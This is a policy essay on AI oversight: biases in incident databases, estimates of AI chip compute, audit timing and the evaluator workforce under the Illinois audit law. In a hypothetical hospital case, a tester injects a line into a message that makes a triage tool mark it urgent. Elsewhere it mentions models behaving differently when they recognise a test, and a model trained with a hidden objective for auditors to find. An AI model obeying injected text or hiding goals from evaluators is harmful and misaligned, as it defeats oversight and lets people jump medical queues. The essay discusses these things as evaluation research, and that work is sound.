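Public databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor can include incidents that companies don't disclose, but they depend on journalists, who cover what is new, dramatic or close to their readers. Suppose that in one year there are 10 faked videos of politicians and 1,000 wrongful refusals of benefits. If the press reports half of the videos and one in 500 of the refusals, the database will contain five videos and two refusals, which makes the videos look more common even though there were 100 times as many refusals.

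News coverage also distorts trends. If newspapers double their coverage of AI, recorded incidents may rise even if the amount of harm stays the same. Countries with a weak press, or whose languages the database covers poorly, will look safer than they are. A database might also record the whole MiDAS affair as one incident, however many people it harmed. Researchers can therefore use the databases to discover kinds of failure, but not to estimate reliably how common they are.

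News databases of incidents could help reveal how many incidents companies leave out of their reports. The method is the one biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, when they mark some fish, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose companies report 40 incidents to an authority, the news databases contain 30 that meet the same definition, and 12 appear in both. The databases then contain 30% of the reported incidents. If they also contain 30% of all incidents, the total is 30 / 0.3 = 100, and companies reported 40% of them.

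This assumes that the two sources are independent. Dramatic incidents are more likely to appear in both, which would make the true total higher than 100. The method also requires matching records of the same incident across the two sources, and anonymised summaries don't contain enough detail for that. The Commission says it wants its reporting rules to align with the OECD's monitor and common reporting framework (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). Alignment would make matching easier for officials who can see the full reports.

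### Counting the world's AI chips

Besides incidents, ecosystem monitoring covers clarifying the risks of AI, predicting how it will develop, assessing its environmental effects and mapping its supply chain, according to Reuel and colleagues. Counting the world's AI chips helps with the last three. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024.

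Nobody publishes that number, so researchers have to work it out. A common way is to start from the sales that chip companies report to investors, divide by the average price to get the number of chips, and multiply by the speed of each chip. Here is an invented example for one seller:

| | First quarter | Nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $60 billion | $90 billion |
| Average price | $30,000 | $36,000 |
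| Chips sold | 2 million | 2.5 million |
| Operations per second, per chip | 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Total operations per second | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Sales rose by half, but computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster for their price. The researchers add up the figures for all the sellers and make a separate estimate for chips that companies such as Google design for their own use.

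The growth rate is more reliable than the total. If the true average price were 20% lower in both quarters, both totals would be 25% higher, but the second would still be twice the first. An error that changes over time, such as a growing discount for big customers, would distort the growth rate too.

Doubling every nine months means growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 16-fold in three years. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated roughly sixfold growth a year. An official who assumed this pace would continue would have expected 216-fold growth in three years, and might have planned for far too many power stations. Even a good estimate is soon out of date, so somebody has to keep producing new ones.

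Policymakers can use the current figure to judge how quickly a rule will become outdated. If the trend continues, quarterly sales of computing power will quadruple in the 18 months between the signing of the Illinois audit law and the start of its audit duty. A register of AI chips would become outdated even faster. At this rate, about half of all computing power ever sold was sold in the last nine months, so a complete register would cover only about half of the total after nine months without updates.

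SB 53 gives such estimates a direct legal use. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the definition of a frontier model, currently one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, still fits the technology. Chip sales figures would help the department forecast how many developers will soon cross that threshold, but it could not use them to determine who owns the chips or what they are running, which is the harder problem treaty inspectors would face.

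This kind of monitoring raises few privacy concerns because it uses totals, and it takes fewer resources than reviewing conversations. Publishing the results and method makes sense because it lets others find mistakes.

### Whether faults come from later changes or poor checks

The case for continuous monitoring would be much stronger if most serious incidents came from faults that arose after the last check. Investigators could establish whether the fault behind each incident was already present at that check. If 30 of 40 were, better checks would be the first priority, but even a perfect annual audit would have missed any that appeared later. Investigators should also establish whether the company's logs contained a warning before the harm occurred, because continuous monitoring is of little use when there are no warning signs to detect.

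Answering these questions requires knowing the root cause of each incident and the history of the system's versions. The EU's code of practice calls for the root cause, while the short forms in California and New York call for neither. New York could fix this without a new law because its office can write rules requiring more information after an incident.

For ordinary systems, researchers could get an answer sooner by collecting monthly hiring figures from 100 employers that have annual bias audits. The figures would show how often, and for how long, hiring tools fell below the legal threshold between audits. Annual audits would be enough if such failures were rare, but if a quarter of the tools failed for months at a time, a monthly count would be worth having, since employers already hold the data.

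The researchers would have to allow for false alarms. If a monthly test wrongly flags a fair tool 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 46%. A single flag should therefore lead to a closer look at the tool before anyone imposes a penalty.

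## What expertise is needed, and is there enough of it?

Searching logs, attacking safeguards and tracing the cause of an incident take different skills, and few people have more than one or two of them. Whether there are enough evaluators depends on what they have to check and who else is on the team.

### What each discipline contributes

Reuel and colleagues matched the open problems in their catalogue to seven technical backgrounds. The table gives one task for each.

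| Background | A task for someone with it |
|---|---|
| Machine learning theory | Work out which training data made a model behave as it does |
| Applied machine learning | Design tests that measure a model's abilities reliably |
| Cybersecurity | Find the ways a thief could copy a model's weights |
| Cryptography | Let an evaluator analyse private records without reading them |
| Hardware engineering | Build chips that resist tampering |
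| Software engineering | Build tools that search huge training datasets for illegal material |
| Mathematics and statistics | Forecast how AI will develop and what effects it will have |

The matching does not link statistics to the reliable testing of models, although working out how much 300 trials without a failure prove is a statistical problem. It links only applied machine learning to turning policy goals into requirements, although that work is at least as much a job for lawyers. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out non-technical fields because their subject was technical governance.

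For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that the work takes technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. They did not expect one person to have all three, and preferred a team of specialists to generalists who knew a little of each. Kalkar and colleagues would add people who can conduct interviews and people who know the place where an organisation uses the system. Gabriella Waters, one of Kalkar's co-authors, has called for testing teams that include disabled people and try out tools in homes and workplaces.

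### A team assesses a medical tool

A hypothetical hospital is considering a tool that sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. The vendor says it is 95% accurate.

A lawyer works out whether the tool counts as a medical device, which affects what the vendor has to prove. A doctor defines "urgent" as needing a reply within two hours. Without their input, the team would have nothing definite to test.

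The statistician asks for the counts behind the 95%. Of the vendor's 1,000 test messages, 50 were urgent. The tool caught 40 of them and wrongly marked 40 of the 950 routine messages as urgent, so it was right 950 times. But a tool that marked every message as routine would also have been right 950 times. The 10 urgent messages that the vendor's tool missed matter more. The doctor reads them and judges that six of the patients would probably have come to no harm by waiting overnight, but four may have been having a stroke or heart attack.

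An auditor traces the test messages back to the hospital's records and discovers that the vendor left out everything not written in English. A machine learning engineer rewords the messages and finds that the tool often misses an emergency if the patient mentions a minor complaint first. A security tester adds a line to a routine message telling the tool to mark it urgent, and the tool does, so anyone who learns the trick can jump the queue. A former stroke patient points out that someone having a stroke may type garbled sentences, which nobody had thought to include.

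Finally, a social scientist spends a week with the nurses. Under the hospital's rules, a nurse should read the routine messages every two hours, but on busy days nobody opens them until the next morning. If the tool misses a stroke in the afternoon, the message could therefore go unread for 15 hours.

The specialists also have to understand one another. Groves and colleagues note that an engineer may struggle to turn a legal doctrine into a measurement, and that a lawyer can help only by explaining it in terms the engineer can use. The team may also have to change as the technology changes. One interviewee thought methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If the hospital let its tool book appointments and order tests, much of the assessment would need redesigning.

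### How many evaluators there are

Qualified evaluators are hard to count because there is no agreement on who qualifies. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of frontier companies. Britain's AI Security Institute is large for this field, with over 100 technical staff, while Apollo Research's team at OpenAI has six people.

Qualified people are also expensive. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that people with both technical and governance skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing. The institute, AVERI, was founded by Miles Brundage to promote audits of frontier developers but does no audits itself. It was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year with all costs included. At that rate, the American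 testing centre's $10 million a year would pay for about 21 people.

Independence rules shrink the pool of experts further, because many of the people who know frontier models best learned about them at the companies that build them, and some still own shares in those companies.

Frontier audits may not need many people. If a yearly audit took 20 people four months, six developers would need 40 people working all year. Timing could be a bigger problem. If all six audits took place in the same four months, they would need 120 people at once. The six companies in the White House accord are all due to engage auditors by 31 December, as Stan reported.

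Checking AI where people use it takes many more people than testing frontier models. If 10,000 employers each had a hiring tool audited every year, and each audit took two people two weeks, the work would occupy about 870 people full-time. Fewer of them would need rare skills, so it should be possible to train them fairly quickly. The shortage of frontier testers is harder to fix because developers also want to hire the few dozen people who can do the work.

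Figures for the whole market mostly concern ordinary business systems. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, gives an estimate that AI assurance added £1.01 billion to the British economy in 2024. Government analysis suggests that this could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. That would mean growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, and the workforce would have to grow almost as fast unless each person did much more work.

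### Whether the law should wait for the workforce

The Illinois law requires yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses, argued that this was impossible because there were no certified auditors, recognised standards or established methods for such audits. It suggested that Illinois first commission a study of whether enough qualified evaluators existed or could realistically emerge.

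Some supporters of the law agree with much of that description. In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), two founders of an AI assurance company write that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Large accounting firms know how to check a company against stated rules but have not yet built knowledge of frontier models into their methods. Evaluation labs have that knowledge, but they test models and do not usually certify compliance. The founders consider this a normal stage. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe.

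The column also cites the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which it says built a profession around auditing companies. But New York had licensed accountants since 1896, so the laws greatly expanded an existing profession. The precedent is weaker than it looks because AI auditing is less established now than accounting was in 1933.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes the best case for going ahead. The law leaves time to prepare, and the audit only checks a company against its own framework. An accounting firm could probably do that with a few technical specialists. Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine people from an audit firm, a security testing firm, a safety non-profit and a university. Assembling such a team takes much less time than training one person to do everything.

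Illinois's requirement therefore seems achievable, but only because it asks so little of auditors. NetChoice's criticism would apply more strongly to a law that required auditors to judge whether a model was safe. Under either kind of law, unclear liability may deter some evaluators. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* warns that nobody knows who would pay if a system passed an evaluation and then caused harm.

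### Whether AI evaluation is a profession

Mittelstadt lists five marks of a formal profession and argues that AI development lacks them. AI evaluation does slightly better.

| Mark of a profession | AI evaluation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Specialised education and training | Short courses and certificates, but no agreed curriculum |
| A public commitment to serve society ahead of private gain | Some evaluators are non-profits with a public mission, but no common pledge binds the rest |
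| A higher standard of care than in ordinary business | Some shared guidance, but no agreed minimum for a sufficient test |
| Enforcement by the profession itself | Firms and associations have their own codes, but cannot stop anyone from practising |
| Licensing | Illinois requires no licence; California and Connecticut plan to approve organisations |

Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment from developers. Apollo Research has its own policy on conflicts of interest and generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market rate. METR refuses payment from the companies it evaluates. Both positions are defensible, but an established profession would probably have a rule against one of them.

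The standard of care is improving. In 2026, a network of government testing institutes completed its first best-practice guidance (NAAIMES, 2026), which the AI Security Institute says is meant to support outside evaluators. The guidance covers choosing tests that fit the purpose of an evaluation, designing the protocol, and running experiments to draw out what the model can do. An evaluator who skipped these steps could now be criticized for departing from published guidance, though nobody could impose a penalty.

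Evaluators may not need to become a single profession. Mittelstadt considers AI developers too varied to treat as one vocation, and the hospital's team is even more varied. Its doctor and lawyer already have licences they could lose. Standards are most needed for the person who leads the team, draws the overall conclusion from its findings and signs the report.

### What the existing credentials test

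| Credential or standard | What it covers | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, from the privacy association IAPP | Individuals | Knowledge of AI law, risk and governance, through an exam |
| Advanced in AI Audit, from the IT auditors' association ISACA | People who already have an audit qualification | Knowledge of how to audit AI, through an exam |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop or use AI | Whether they have a suitable system for managing it |
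| ISO/IEC 42006 | Firms that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether they are competent and impartial |

None of the four requires anyone to find a fault in a working model. Groves and colleagues also class the IAPP's training as aimed at people who work inside a company, who need different skills from outside auditors. One of their interviewees complained that a company could meet some parts of ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

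UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is developing a scheme to accredit firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS would check the certifying firm, which would check the company's management system, but neither would have to test what the company's AI does.

Britain also plans to certify individuals who work in AI assurance. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, the science department (DSIT) considered certifying individuals, certifying assurance methods and accrediting firms. According to Burges Salmon, it put individuals first and left the other two as longer-term goals. A consortium led by BCS is to produce a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. techUK's *One year on* (2026) lists a fund for innovation in assurance among the roadmap's other immediate actions. Starting with individuals is practical, but it fits poorly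 with the evidence that good assessments depend on teams. For example, certifying each member of the hospital's team would not show that the team had thought to include a stroke patient.

People in the field disagree about how tightly to control entry to it. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", and would set up accreditation first. Brown has a financial interest in the answer, since BABL AI sells audits and trains auditors, but a hospital choosing between two firms with impressive websites does have this problem.

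Licensing evaluators risks letting the first licence holders decide who gets the next licences. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that close ties between evaluators and company staff could produce an ideological "monoculture". If such a group wrote the licensing exam, it might reward people for sharing its views as well as for their skills. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought their own organisation was the best one to certify evaluators. Certification may also fail to attract the best people, because experienced evaluators can find work without it. Holding a certificate could then come to suggest a lack of experience.

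Licensing by task would reduce these problems. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving organisations for defined kinds of work, so an organisation qualified to evaluate AI tutors would not automatically be allowed to evaluate an AI system's hacking skills. Organisations could combine their expertise as long as one of them remained accountable. New organisations could then enter the field by showing that they do one kind of work well.

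### Testing evaluators with blind cases

Forensic laboratories have a more direct way to check competence. In a proficiency test, an outside provider prepares evidence with a known answer, such as two prints from the same finger, and checks whether the examiner reaches it. People, like AI models, may behave differently when they recognise a test, so some laboratories make the tests blind by mixing them in with ordinary casework. Houston's laboratory has done this since 2015. Kalkar and colleagues want similar tests for AI evaluators, blind where feasible, from providers that meet ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for running proficiency tests.

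Audits of hiring tools would suit this method. A cooperating vendor could hire an auditor in the usual way and hand over records with some applicants missing, as in the earlier hiring example, to see whether the auditor noticed. The test would need clean cases too, or an auditor could pass by finding fault with everything. With ten faulty cases and ten clean ones, an auditor who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

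Blind cases would be much harder to arrange for frontier AI, where an audit takes months and the evaluators know the few companies well. Evaluators could instead take open tests on models with planted faults. Anthropic tried something like this in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could not see the model's internal workings or its training data, so the results partly reflected access. A fair test of skill would give every team the same access.

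Passing such a test shows that an evaluator can apply a method well, but not that the method is valid.

### How much of the work AI can do

AI already does much of the reading an investigation requires. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, one person would have needed about 45 working weeks to read everything once, at half an hour per transcript and a minute per message or file. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, so they could not have covered the material without AI agents.

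AI tools still need supervision. They can miss severe problems, as Anthropic's automated alignment tests did, and they can have a conflict of interest, as Claude did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Using a different developer's model would remove the most obvious conflict, but models trained on similar data may miss the same problems.

People can check an AI reader by rereading a random sample of the transcripts it cleared. If they reread 60 and find no missed problems, then by the rule of three, up to about 5% of the cleared transcripts could still contain one. In the Hugging Face case, which had roughly 1,300 transcripts, that could mean about 65 transcripts with missed problems. Such a check may be good enough for describing how agents usually behaved, but not for ruling out a single serious act.

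In the hospital, an AI tool could have written thousands of reworded messages and scored the replies. It would not have noticed that nobody opened the routine pile until morning, because that wasn't in any record. The lead auditor who signs an Illinois report also needs to understand the work well enough to defend it. AI will probably do more to relieve the shortage of people who run tests than the shortage of people who can judge whether a test is meaningful. It could even worsen the second shortage by taking over the routine work that junior evaluators learn from.

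### Finding out who is right

The first Illinois audits will provide some evidence on whether demand creates a workforce. Researchers could count how many qualified teams compete for each audit in 2028 and again in 2030. If most developers can find only one or two teams, NetChoice was largely right about the timing. A rise in numbers would not by itself prove it wrong, because firms might relabel their existing staff. The new teams would also have to do as well as established ones at finding the same planted faults.

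The same kind of test could show whether evaluators should need a certificate to practise. Researchers would give one case each to about 80 certificate holders and 80 practising evaluators without certificates. If the true success rates were 80% for certificate holders and 60% for the others, a study of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the certificate holders did no better, requiring the certificate would exclude evaluators without improving audits.

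Researchers could test whether shared views weaken evaluations by having two kinds of team examine the same system. Some teams would include only people from AI labs and evaluators close to those labs, while others would also include a clinician, a social scientist or someone the system had harmed. If the mixed teams found important faults that the others consistently missed, regulators would have good reason to require evaluation by a mixed team as a condition of any licence.
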